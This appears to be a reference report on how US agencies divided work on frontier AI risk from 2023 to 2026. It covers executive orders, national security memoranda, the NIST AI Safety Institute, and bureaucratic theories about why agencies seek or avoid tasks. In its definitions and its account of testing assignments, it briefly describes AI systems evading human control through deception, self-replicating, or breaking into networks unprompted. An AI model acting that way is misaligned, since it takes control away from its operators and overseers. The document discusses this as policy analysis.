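# US agency claims on AI safety and security, 2023 to 2025

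## What counts as claiming a risk, and what theories of bureaucracy predict

Since 2023 several US agencies have worked on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Officials in two administrations have worried that the same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into critical networks. No agency was responsible for these risks when the models appeared. President Biden assigned much of the work in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (the 2023 executive order), and a year later divided AI testing among agencies in National Security Memorandum 25 (the 2024 memorandum). President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (the 2026 executive order), he set up classified measurement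 of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before their release.

The resulting division of labour is puzzling. The government's main tester of frontier models was a small unit with about $10 million a year at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory that normally works on measurement and technical standards. The unit opened as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has used the initials CAISSI since autumn 2026; "the NIST institute" refers to it under all three names. The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, spends more than $800 billion a year and has an obvious interest in weapons and cyberattacks, yet it and the other large security departments worked mostly on narrower matters.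 Economists and political scientists have long argued about why agencies seek some tasks and avoid others, and their theories differ enough that the American record on AI could contradict some of them.

### Frontier risk and narrower harms

Frontier risk means severe, large-scale harm from frontier models. It covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of human control. Weapons and most cyberattacks are misuse, where a person wants to do harm and a model makes it easier. Loss of control can happen without anyone wanting to do harm, when a system pursues something its operators did not intend and they fail to notice or can no longer correct or stop it.

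The distinction matters for agencies because misuse and failures of control call for different knowledge. Security agencies have studied weapon builders and hackers for decades. They know which facts about a pathogen or a warhead are dangerous, and some of those facts are secret, so only people with clearances can judge a model's answers. Nobody in government had comparable experience of software that works against its operators. Testing whether a model will explain a step in making a nerve agent does not show whether it would evade a shutdown. Cyberattacks can involve either kind of danger. A criminal who directs a model to break into a hospital's computers is misusing it, while an AI agent that breaks in without instruction is a failure of control, even if the hospital can't tell the two intrusions apart. An agency that reports work on "cyber" risk from AI may mean either one, so it is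 worth checking which.

Narrower harms are harms from AI within an agency's existing business, such as fraud, discrimination, insecure government systems or power grid failures. They are narrower in scope but can still be serious, as when a faulty program causes thousands of people to be refused benefits. The same subject can involve both narrower harms and frontier risk. Officials working on AI and the grid deal with a narrower harm when they check the software a utility uses to balance its load, but with frontier risk when they ask whether next year's models could help attackers black out a whole region. Office titles are an even less reliable guide than subject, since "AI safety" can refer to either category.

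### Claims, assignments and five questions

An agency claims a risk when it publicly moves to take responsibility for it, through a new office, a rule, a budget request, an agreement or a stated mission. An assignment is a task that the President or Congress gives an agency, whether or not the agency sought it. The President ordered many of the actions that look like claims in the AI record, though agencies seldom emphasize this in press releases about new AI offices.

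Claims and assignments are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest, because an agency may have campaigned for a task that Congress then assigned to it. In 1905 Congress moved the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to the Department of Agriculture. The text of the act shows only the assignment, but political scientist Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) describes the transfer as the project of Gifford Pinchot, the Agriculture Department's chief forester, who pushed it through over the opposition of the Speaker of the House. Pinchot relied on friends in professional and scientific circles, publicised his bureau's accomplishments on a huge scale and built a coalition that included both the Sierra Club and western ranchers' organisations.

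It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that officials caused a change because it suited them. From 1988 British governments moved administrative work out of the ministries and into separate bodies, the Next Steps agencies. One theory, discussed below, implied that senior civil servants had encouraged the change because it suited them. *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) drew on interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments and concluded that politicians had played the major part. Even so, the reform may well have suited some of the officials.

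Five questions, put to every agency in turn, help to keep these possibilities apart:

- Which harms did the agency name: misuse of frontier models, loss of control, or only narrower harms?
- What instrument did it use: advice, voluntary testing or compulsory reports?
- What money did it seek for the work?
- Who moved first: the agency, the President or Congress?
- Did the effort last?

This scheme was devised for this reference, and none of the theorists discussed here uses it. The instruments range from weak to strong. Advice binds nobody and takes few resources. Voluntary testing, including pre-deployment testing (an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it), needs skilled staff and the developers' consent. Compulsory reports need legal authority, which companies can challenge in court and a later administration can decline to use. An agency's published budget request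 is an imperfect sign of what its leaders wanted, because the White House budget office clears requests before they reach Congress, but it still shows more commitment than a speech does.

This report judges who moved first by dates before it considers stated motives. An agency made a claim if it acted publicly before any order. If it acted after an order, it was carrying out an assignment, and only work beyond what the order required counts as a claim. Interviews and memoirs can correct this picture, but they need to be used with some caution. Marsh and colleagues note rational-choice theorists' worry that officials reconstruct their reasons after the event, but themselves regard interviews as necessary evidence of how officials saw their choices. The last question, about survival, matters largely because the President changed in January 2025. A unit counts as having survived only if its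 staff went on doing recognisably the same work, whether or not its name changed.

### Budgets, and the kind of work officials like

The simplest account of what agencies want is that officials maximise their bureau's total budget, as the economist William Niskanen assumed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). An official may care about salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, or the ease of running the bureau and making changes. Niskanen contended that all of these rise with the budget, so even a public-spirited official with plans for reform behaves like a budget maximiser. He also argued that because a bureau supplies its whole output for a lump sum, rather than selling by the unit as a firm does, the legislature faces something close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

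In the model, a bureau produces output Q, and the value to the public of one more unit is V = a − bQ, which falls as output grows. The most the legislature will pay for Q units is the sum of those values, B = aQ − (b/2)Q². The minimum cost of Q units is TC = cQ + dQ². Officials increase output until the budget peaks, at Q = a/b, or only just covers the cost, at Q = 2(a − c)/(b + 2d), whichever comes first.

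Niskanen's worked example sets the demand parameters at a = 200 and b = 1 and the cost parameters at c = 75 and d = 0.25. A competitive industry would produce 100 units and leave consumers a surplus of 5,000. The bureau produces about 167 units on a budget of about 19,400 and leaves consumers no surplus. Its last unit costs about 158 but is worth only about 33, and the surplus on the early units offsets the loss on the later ones. An auditor would find no waste because every dollar goes into production. Slack appears only when demand is higher. At a = 400, the bureau produces 400 units on a budget of 80,000, although the minimum cost is 70,000. Niskanen inferred that new bureaus watch their costs closely and that bureaus facing a rapid rise in demand do not. He also expected officials to spend much of their time promoting their product, "citing public 'need' or military 'requirement'", and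 trying to keep rival bureaus out.

In these terms, public alarm about AI is a rise in *a*. The model predicts that any agency with a plausible connection to frontier risk will ask for money to deal with it, and for more as alarm grows. The model cannot easily explain an agency that turns such money down, or lets a rival have the task when it could have had the budget itself.

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, thought the model got senior officials wrong. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, criticised theories of this family for being vague about what officials want and for treating every agency as a hierarchy that delivers a service itself. He also pointed out that Niskanen used "budget" sometimes for the bureau's own budget and sometimes for the budget of a whole programme. The difference is large for an agency that passes most of its money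 on to others, because its top officials may gain little from a bigger total. Campaigning for a budget also takes effort, so a rational official will do it only if the gain, multiplied by the chance that their own effort will affect the outcome, outweighs that effort.

Dunleavy's alternative is called bureau-shaping. As Marsh and colleagues summarise it, senior officials care most about the status and quality of their work, and they particularly like giving policy advice. So they reorganise their agencies, change working practices and relations with outside partners, compete with other bureaus, and move troublesome routine work to separate bodies or contract it out. They may even accept budget cuts if they are left with a small unit that does interesting work near the centre of power.

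For AI, the theory implies that senior officials will want a small policy or advisory unit and will leave repetitive work, such as running batteries of tests or processing companies' reports, to laboratories, contractors or other agencies. Leaders who fought to build a large inspectorate under their own management would be hard for the theory to explain. In a later restatement, *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, Dunleavy (2019) holds that motives differ with the type of agency. Some top officials, for example in defence, may oversupply, while others, in areas such as welfare, create queues or cut too deeply. A growing AI budget at the Defense Department would therefore be weaker evidence against bureau-shaping than the same growth at a civilian agency.

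### Autonomy and the core mission

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that agencies maximise any one thing. His *Bureaucracy* (1989) rejects economists' habit of treating agencies like firms that all pursue a comparable goal, as davekasten's review of the book notes. Wilson divided an agency's people into operators, who do its basic work; managers, who stand between the operators and the political world; and executives. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) describes his executives as guarding the organisation's turf and trying to preserve its autonomy. By autonomy Wilson meant something like freedom from rivals and outside constraints, and an agency can lose it by growing.

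Wilson's best evidence is that agencies have tried to avoid new work. J. Edgar Hoover, an FBI director famous for his appetite for power, kept the bureau out of drug and organised crime cases because he feared they would corrupt his agents or blur their focus. In 1947 the Army worked to create a separate air force so that its own air unit would not overwhelm it. The Social Security agency tried to avoid taking on disability payments. A Goodreads review cites these cases as proof that agencies are less "imperialistic" than people suppose. Applied to AI, Wilson's view predicts that an agency will pass up a frontier-risk task, even a well-funded one, if it brings shared control, hostile hearings or quarrels with the companies its staff already depend on. An agency that sought contested work it would have to share with two other departments would be hard to explain on this view.

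Morton Halperin, who had served in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, argues in Brookings' *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* that departments and individuals have interests to preserve and promote. A decision that looks like a single national strategy may be a shaky compromise between them. He is most concerned with an organisation's "essence", the dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. A plainer term is core mission, the activity that an agency's own staff regard as its reason for existing. Officials defend it fiercely and are often indifferent to tasks outside it.

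Wilson's and Halperin's theories would explain many of the same events, including the Army's release of its air force. They differ on tasks that fit an agency's core mission but bring in outside supervision. Halperin expects officials to accept such a task because someone else might otherwise do their central work, while Wilson expects executives to hesitate. For frontier AI risk, Halperin's theory predicts that nuclear weapons scientists will test models for nuclear knowledge, signals-intelligence staff will test them for hacking, and no established agency will take on loss of control, since it is not core to any agency's mission. This prediction would be wrong if a long-standing security agency put serious effort into loss of control without being ordered to.

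### Reputation

Carpenter defines bureaucratic autonomy differently. It occurs when officials act on their own wishes and politicians and organised interests defer to them, even though those politicians and interests would have preferred a different action or none. Politicians defer when an agency has a reputation for services found nowhere else in the polity and draws support from varied groups that no single party, class or interest can claim. Publicity helps, and Pinchot's Forest Service mailed out more than nine million circulars a year, but the reputation has to rest on real capacity. Carpenter's successful agencies also had more talent and cohesion than the failures.

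Money mattered less. The Reclamation Act of 1902 gave the Interior Department more than $100 million in discretionary spending to develop dry land in the West. A decade later its Reclamation Service had squandered the funds, and Congress put all its projects under external review. The Agriculture and Post Office departments did better by starting with small experimental programmes and building support for them over many years. In this theory, then, an agency can succeed with a small budget. An AI testing unit would be vulnerable if a weapons laboratory, a private evaluator or the developers themselves could run the same tests as well, because politicians could close it without losing the tests. Carpenter predicts that a unit with rare skills and supporters in both parties will keep its work under a President who dislikes it. The prediction would be wrong if such a unit disappeared or if an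 easily replaced one flourished.

Moshe Maor argued in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims* (2010) that a regulator is most likely to announce that it has legal authority over a novel technology when its reputation is at stake. This can happen when new information emerges about how serious the expected harm is, or when a rival regulator tries to formalise its own authority or fails to do so despite being officially required to. Maor found this pattern in all four cases he studied, in which the Food and Drug Administration asserted jurisdiction over gene therapy, complex laboratory-developed diagnostic tests, human tissue transplants and human cloning.

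Maor counts only formal assertions of statutory power as claims, while this report also counts actions such as opening a new office or making a budget request. Applied to this broader class, the theory still predicts that agencies will make claims soon after new evidence of danger or a move by a rival. A burst of claims in a quiet period would count against the theory, as would silence after an alarming discovery. When a rival appears, Wilson expects executives to stay away from territory they would have to share, whereas Maor expects regulators to announce their authority quickly because their standing is threatened.

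### If politicians decide

All these theories start from what officials want. A rival account holds that presidents and congressional committees make the important choices and that agencies' preferences matter little. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, reached a version of this account by changing Niskanen's model so that the legislature bargains instead of passively buying. In their version, budget-maximising officials do not necessarily produce too much, and the remedies Niskanen's followers favoured, competition between bureaus and private provision, do not necessarily help. The growth of government depends mainly on the legislature. Dunleavy concedes that in the United States, delegation to agencies depends directly on political factors, especially in Congress. The rival account also has a democratic argument in its favour, because explanations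 that focus on agencies' wishes can obscure the President's power and relieve high officials of responsibility for what they ordered.

The prediction is that agencies start work on frontier risk when someone orders or funds it and stop when the order ends. Sustained work before October 2023, or work that continued after January 2025 without a new instruction, would contradict this.

The test is hard to apply because the President chooses the people who run the agencies. When a Secretary of Commerce announces a new office, the decision may reflect the preference of the department, the Secretary or the White House. Wilson's three levels help somewhat. The case for an agency preference is stronger if the agency's scientists and middle managers had begun the work before the executives announced it, and much weaker if the office opened with only a director, drawn from the White House staff.

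### An invented case

Suppose Congress offers an agency with a $1 billion budget another $300 million a year to license every frontier model before release. Developers promise to sue over each refusal. Two committees plan hearings, and the bill gives another department a veto over every licence. The $300 million would cover the lawyers as well as the inspectors.

Niskanen's theory predicts that the agency's leaders will accept the bill and probably lobby for it, because it raises their budget by 30 per cent, and their salaries, power and reputation rise with it. Wilson's theory predicts that they will refuse, or suggest that the other department is better suited to the task, because the task would give judges, committees and a rival control over their staff's time. The detail about the lawyers matters because without it, a defender of Niskanen could explain a refusal by saying that the money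 fell short of the true cost of the work, and in the model no bureau can operate below its minimum cost. With that detail included, a refusal contradicts Niskanen's theory, and an eager acceptance contradicts Wilson's. Without the veto, the lawsuits and the hearings, both theories would predict acceptance, so an agency's acceptance of an easy, well-funded task doesn't favor either theory.

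## How presidents divided the work among agencies

Between October 2023 and June 2026, two presidents divided the work among agencies in four main documents: the 2023 executive order, the 2024 national security memorandum, an AI Action Plan in July 2025 and a second national security memorandum in June 2026. Only Congress can give agencies money, so they had to find staff and funds for these tasks within their budgets or ask for more.

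### The 2023 executive order

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) runs to 36 pages and covers subjects as different as visas and veterans' healthcare. Nearly all the work on frontier risk is in section 4, much of which depends on the term "dual-use foundation model".

Under the order's definition, developers train such a model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data, so people need not label it. The model has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological,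 radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The first two examples are misuse and the third is loss of control, so a presidential order covered loss of control by October 2023. It is unclear from the wording whether the model itself evades control or a person uses it to escape supervision. But the order also required companies to report test results on "self-replication or propagation", which suggests that the drafters had the model's own behaviour in mind. The definition includes models with safeguards, because someone may find a way around them. A model that refuses to explain a nerve agent still counts if it has the ability to do so.

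Biden based compulsory reporting on computing power as a stand-in for a model's abilities, which cannot be measured before the model exists. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, though real training runs do not sustain that speed. Reports on clusters could therefore show where a reportable model might be trained before training began.

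The order counts its deadlines in days from 30 October 2023. Converted to dates, the main tasks in section 4 were these:

| Agency | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Guidelines for developing AI safely, and an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities | 26 July 2024 |
| NIST | Guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws | 26 July 2024 |
| NIST | Start work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA | 27 April 2024 |
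| Commerce | Require reports from developers of dual-use foundation models and owners of large clusters | 28 January 2024 |
| Commerce | Propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | 28 January 2024 |
| Commerce | Report to the President on models whose weights (parameters) anyone can download | 26 July 2024 |
| Energy | Plan and, funds permitting, build tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats | 26 July 2024 |
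| Homeland Security | Evaluate the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and report to the President | 27 April 2024 |
| Homeland Security | Put NIST's AI risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure | 27 April 2024 |
| Homeland Security | Set up an advisory AI Safety and Security Board | No date |
| Homeland Security and Defense | Each run a pilot using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems, then report | 27 April 2024; report by 26 July 2024 |
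| Defense | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | 27 February 2024 |

The Defense Department received very little of this work. Its pilot was about using AI to defend military networks, and its biosecurity task was to commission an outside study. Biden did not tell it to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its leaders would have had to volunteer for that testing, so the department's absence from it in 2024 is only weak evidence that they avoided it.

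The order also did not clearly assign loss of control to any agency. The Department of Energy's tools had to cover weapons, infrastructure and energy security, and Homeland Security's evaluation covered weapons. The order named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples for NIST's benchmarks. NIST officials could have read their general instructions on safety as including models that deceive their operators, but section 4 did not require them to. Section 4 also did not mention an AI Safety Institute, which matters for judging who created one.

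The order's commands did not apply to independent regulators, because its definition of "agency" excludes them. Biden could only encourage the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its existing powers. An action by an independent regulator is therefore easier to interpret as a claim on AI safety and security than the same action by a department that had a deadline to meet.

### The 2024 memorandum

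Section 4.8 of the 2023 order required two senior White House officials to run an interagency process and submit a proposed national security memorandum to the President by 26 July 2024. Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The memorandum also has a classified annex.

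Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, divided the testing of models by type of risk and by secrecy:

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI | National Security Agency (NSA), capability due by 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy | Energy, capability due by 21 February 2025 |
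| Chemical and biological weapons | AISI | Shared: joint roadmap due by 22 May 2025, Energy pilot by 21 July 2025 |
| Models acting autonomously | AISI | No agency named |

The memorandum made AISI, as the NIST institute was then called, the government's primary point of contact for private developers. AISI was to lead voluntary, unclassified pre-deployment testing and had to seek such tests of at least two frontier models by 22 April 2025. These tests were "subject to private sector cooperation" because the institute could not compel anyone to hand over a model. By the same date, AISI had to issue guidance on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models and develop or recommend benchmarks. Its first annual report to the President was due by 21 July.

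This assignment was more specific than NIST's in 2023, particularly on loss of control. The institute had to test whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous capabilities. Halperin's theory predicts that no established agency will take on loss of control. Biden's decision to give it to a new agency fits that prediction, but doesn't show that any older agency had turned the work down.

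The NSA, the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, had to use its AI Security Center to develop rapid classified tests of how far models could aid offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department would act mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Its testers needed access to secret weapons data and the legal and technical means to bring companies' models into secure facilities. The department had to complete its first evaluations by 22 April 2025, each within 30 days of receiving a model, and send the President a first annual assessment by 21 July.

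Chemical and biological risks fit this scheme less neatly. The institute would do the unclassified tests, but no agency got the lead on classified ones. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute had to write a roadmap together, in consultation with the Defense Department. Homeland Security would contribute information about threats and help interpret results, while Energy would set up a pilot project with the facilities and expertise for classified tests. The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for offensive weapons development. The executives Wilson describes would find this task unattractive, because three agencies shared responsibility for it and none could settle a disagreement alone.

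Agencies that conducted or funded safety tests were also formally required to send the institute the results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer. Its authority did not extend to the government's own use of AI, however, and departments considering a system for military or intelligence purposes would evaluate it themselves.

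All of these testing deadlines fell after Biden left office. The earliest, for the Department of Energy and the NSA, came 32 days into the next presidency.

### What ended in January 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including the 2023 order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) ended the order's instructions, including the one requiring Commerce to collect reports from developers, but did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under them. Trump told two White House officials to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

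A second order later that month, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), set up a more detailed review for AI. It required three presidential advisers to work with agency heads to identify actions that conflicted with a policy of American AI dominance. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. A guideline that NIST had published in 2024 therefore remained in place unless someone decided to change it. The institute also remained, since the revoked order had not created it by name.

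Some legal powers also survived. Biden had based the rules for cloud companies on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. In a letter to Congress on 17 March 2025, the White House reported that the emergency remained in effect. Biden had based the reports from developers on the Defense Production Act, which a president can't revoke because it is an act of Congress. Commerce was no longer instructed to use these powers as Biden wanted, but a later president could issue new instructions.

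The 2024 memorandum was not on the list of revocations. Trump ordered his National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. After the 2024 election, LawAI, a legal research group, had considered the memorandum's future uncertain because Trump could rescind it on his first day, but national security policy tends to carry over between administrations. The memorandum did carry over in the following months, and a 2025 podcast, Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, described it as still in place. Its position was awkward because it took its definitions from the revoked order.

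If politicians rather than agencies decide, work on frontier risk should stop when the order behind it ends. This test is weaker for the NIST institute, the Energy Department and the NSA because a presidential instruction for them to test models was still unrevoked after January 2025. An agency that kept testing that spring may have wanted to, or may simply have been obeying that instruction. Homeland Security's advisory board is a clearer case because the order that required it was no longer in force.

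### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Trump's second order also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House released it on 23 July 2025. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, criticises the 2023 order for foreshadowing "an onerous regulatory regime". It lists tasks for agencies under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", mostly without deadlines. These are weaker than the commands in an executive order, though an agency head who ignored them would be ignoring the President's published policy.

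The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* kept the central role in testing with the NIST institute, which had become CAISI the month before. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan called on CAISI to evaluate national security risks together with the developers of frontier models. The plan lists this work under international diplomacy and security, separate from the domestic measures on innovation. It also called on CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, a task with no equivalent in the 2024 memorandum. CAISI would convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare their evaluation methods.

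The other departments received research and narrower work. Energy and the National Science Foundation would invest in places to test AI systems in secure, realistic settings. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would update its instructions for responding to cyber incidents. The Defense Department would track how quickly American and foreign security agencies adopted AI, and would join Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI and others in organising a hackathon to test AI systems for weaknesses.

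One recommendation came close to addressing loss of control. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds risky research for the Defense Department, would lead a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and resistance to attack, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. The stated reason was that the military can't easily rely on systems whose behaviour it can't predict. This research could help people keep control of frontier models in general, but the plan did not make the Defense Department responsible for checking companies' models. LawAI nevertheless judged the proposals useful for frontier AI security, and argued that both parties should prioritise the government's capacity to guard against AI-assisted weapons.

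### The June 2026 memorandum

The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the next directive to 5 June 2026, three days after the 2026 executive order. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The 2024 division of testing had therefore been in force for just over nineteen months, more than sixteen of them under Trump.

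Trump's new document replaced the 2024 one but put nothing in place of most of the earlier division of work among agencies. It was not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, who had been among the recipients in 2024, and it did not mention NIST or its institute. It did not repeat the Energy Department's duty to test models for nuclear and radiological knowledge, or the shared work on chemical and biological risks. Most of it concerned getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. It gave the Defense Secretary 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons, and several agencies 120 days to speed up their buying of models.

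Security agencies did receive some related tasks. The Defense Secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security by 3 October 2026. The Defense and Energy departments, the intelligence director and the NSA had until the same date to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from threats including malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's outputs. The memorandum also requires research on controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. As in the Action Plan, the concern is mainly with systems that the government itself uses.

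The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gave two reasons for discarding the 2024 document: it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. Neither reason concerns testing frontier models. The second is also hard to reconcile with the text, where Biden asked for procurement rules that would give the government access to a wide range of systems in a competitive market. Officials may have dropped the 2024 testing scheme because they disliked it, or because it belonged to a document they disliked for other reasons.

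Commentators disagreed about the direction of policy. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the two June directives as a more cautious, custodial approach after a period in which companies were fairly unrestricted. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, describes the memorandum as removing restraints. EPIC has the better case on the memorandum alone, since the memorandum's provisions mostly speed up adoption. Klare's reading also draws on the executive order, which dealt with the government's access to models before release.

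The memorandum leaves agencies' legal authority intact, so Commerce could keep testing models with developers' consent even after its assignment was rescinded. The Action Plan still recommended that it do so. Trump also promised a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign tasks that the public text leaves out.

### Who drafted the orders

Agencies help write the presidential orders that bind them, so these documents do not reliably separate the President's decisions from the agencies' own. The 2024 memorandum came out of an interagency process, and in his January 2025 order Trump directed White House advisers to prepare the Action Plan in coordination with the heads of relevant agencies. During drafting, an agency could ask for a task it wanted and later describe itself as following orders, or it could have an unwanted task removed without any sign of the refusal in the published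 text.

The 2024 memorandum excludes nuclear risk from the institute's work and gives Energy the lead on testing for it. On Halperin's theory, Energy's officials would have fought for that exclusion to protect their core mission. But White House staff could also have written it unprompted, since Energy already had the weapons data and the cleared scientists. The wording would be the same in either case, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

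Smaller differences in wording are just as ambiguous. Under the memorandum, the NSA "shall develop" its testing capability within 120 days, while Energy "shall seek to develop" its own in the same time. Energy's lawyers may have bargained for the softer phrase, or the drafters may have doubted that Congress would pay for the facilities in time.

Drafts, comments and minutes could settle such questions, but most of them are closed. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request a former president's files only after five years, which for Biden means January 2030, and some categories, including confidential advice, can stay closed for twelve. Agencies can withhold internal deliberations for up to 25 years. Until then, the better evidence is what an agency did before the drafting began, especially if it had already hired staff or built tests for a task that the President later assigned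 to it. The 2023 order required the Energy Department to use "existing solutions where possible", which is a hint of such earlier work.

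## The AI Safety Institute at NIST

NIST, the measurement laboratory that houses the institute, was founded in 1901. Its scientists keep the reference standards for length, time and mass, and they write technical guidelines, including widely used ones on cybersecurity. NIST has no power over the companies whose products it studies, so it cannot license those products, fine the manufacturers or demand their records. Companies follow the guidelines because customers expect it, or because a regulator or a contract requires it. In January 2023 NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which Congress had asked for in a 2020 law. NIST therefore had staff working on AI when Biden signed the 2023 executive order, though the framework covered AI systems of every kind, not frontier models in particular.

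### Launch, leaders and money

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in a speech to the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. According to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, the institute would evaluate known and emerging risks of frontier models and form a partnership with its British counterpart. The department's announcement, reproduced in WKGC's *US establishes AI Safety Institute to lead efforts on trustworthy AI* (2023), also promised standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and testing environments for researchers. The institute's first tasks therefore covered both frontier risks and narrower harms, since authenticating content mainly defends against fakes and fraud.

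The 2023 executive order does not mention the institute, though news reports often credit the order with creating it. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* attributes its creation to President Biden's direction. Biden may have given that direction unprompted, or Commerce officials may have proposed the institute and obtained his approval. The White House was at least coordinating the timing, since Vice President Harris announced six other AI initiatives in Britain on the same day, as MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* reported. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said she was thrilled that NIST was taking on the role, but a director would say that even about an unwelcome task. On this evidence, NIST seems more likely to have been assigned the role than to have claimed it.

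The institute's leaders came from both policy and technical backgrounds. In February 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House, while Tabassi was a NIST scientist who had led the work on the risk framework. In April, Raimondo added five people, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, as head of AI safety. She also set up a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups to contribute to the institute's work.

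The institute opened without an appropriation of its own. In January 2024 two Republican and two Democratic senators asked for $10 million to set it up, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Three House members from each party made the same request a month later, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens. Congress then provided up to $10 million.

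NIST wanted much more money for AI. Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group, urged House appropriators in a coalition letter to grant NIST's request for $47.7 million in additional research funding, citing the work of running the institute. The request fits Niskanen's theory that bureaucrats try to maximize their budgets, although the White House clears such requests and the money was not for the institute alone. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Congress kept the institute at $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026.

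### Early objections

Some of the earliest opposition came from NIST's own employees. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported in early 2024 that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. Its sources, at least two anonymous people, said that Raimondo had chosen him and that the hiring had been rushed. Employees feared for NIST's objectivity because of Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and to longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future. Critics of effective altruism argue that its concern with catastrophe draws attention away from measurable harms such as bias and ordinary cyberattacks.

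Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended Christiano's appointment in comments to VentureBeat. He considered Christiano extremely qualified for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the 2023 executive order had given NIST. The order's deadlines also called for quick hiring. But Kaushik sympathised with the scientists too. NIST was used to methodical, well-grounded measurement, and the institute would have to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models.

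It is unclear how widespread the discontent was. Ars Technica found no public statement from any NIST employee who was considering leaving, and the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing. If the account is right, it illustrates Halperin's point about core missions, because the scientists were defending a particular way of working against a task that did not yet suit it. The objection also shows that NIST had no single preference, since Raimondo and Locascio could welcome the institute while people in the laboratories resented how it was being staffed.

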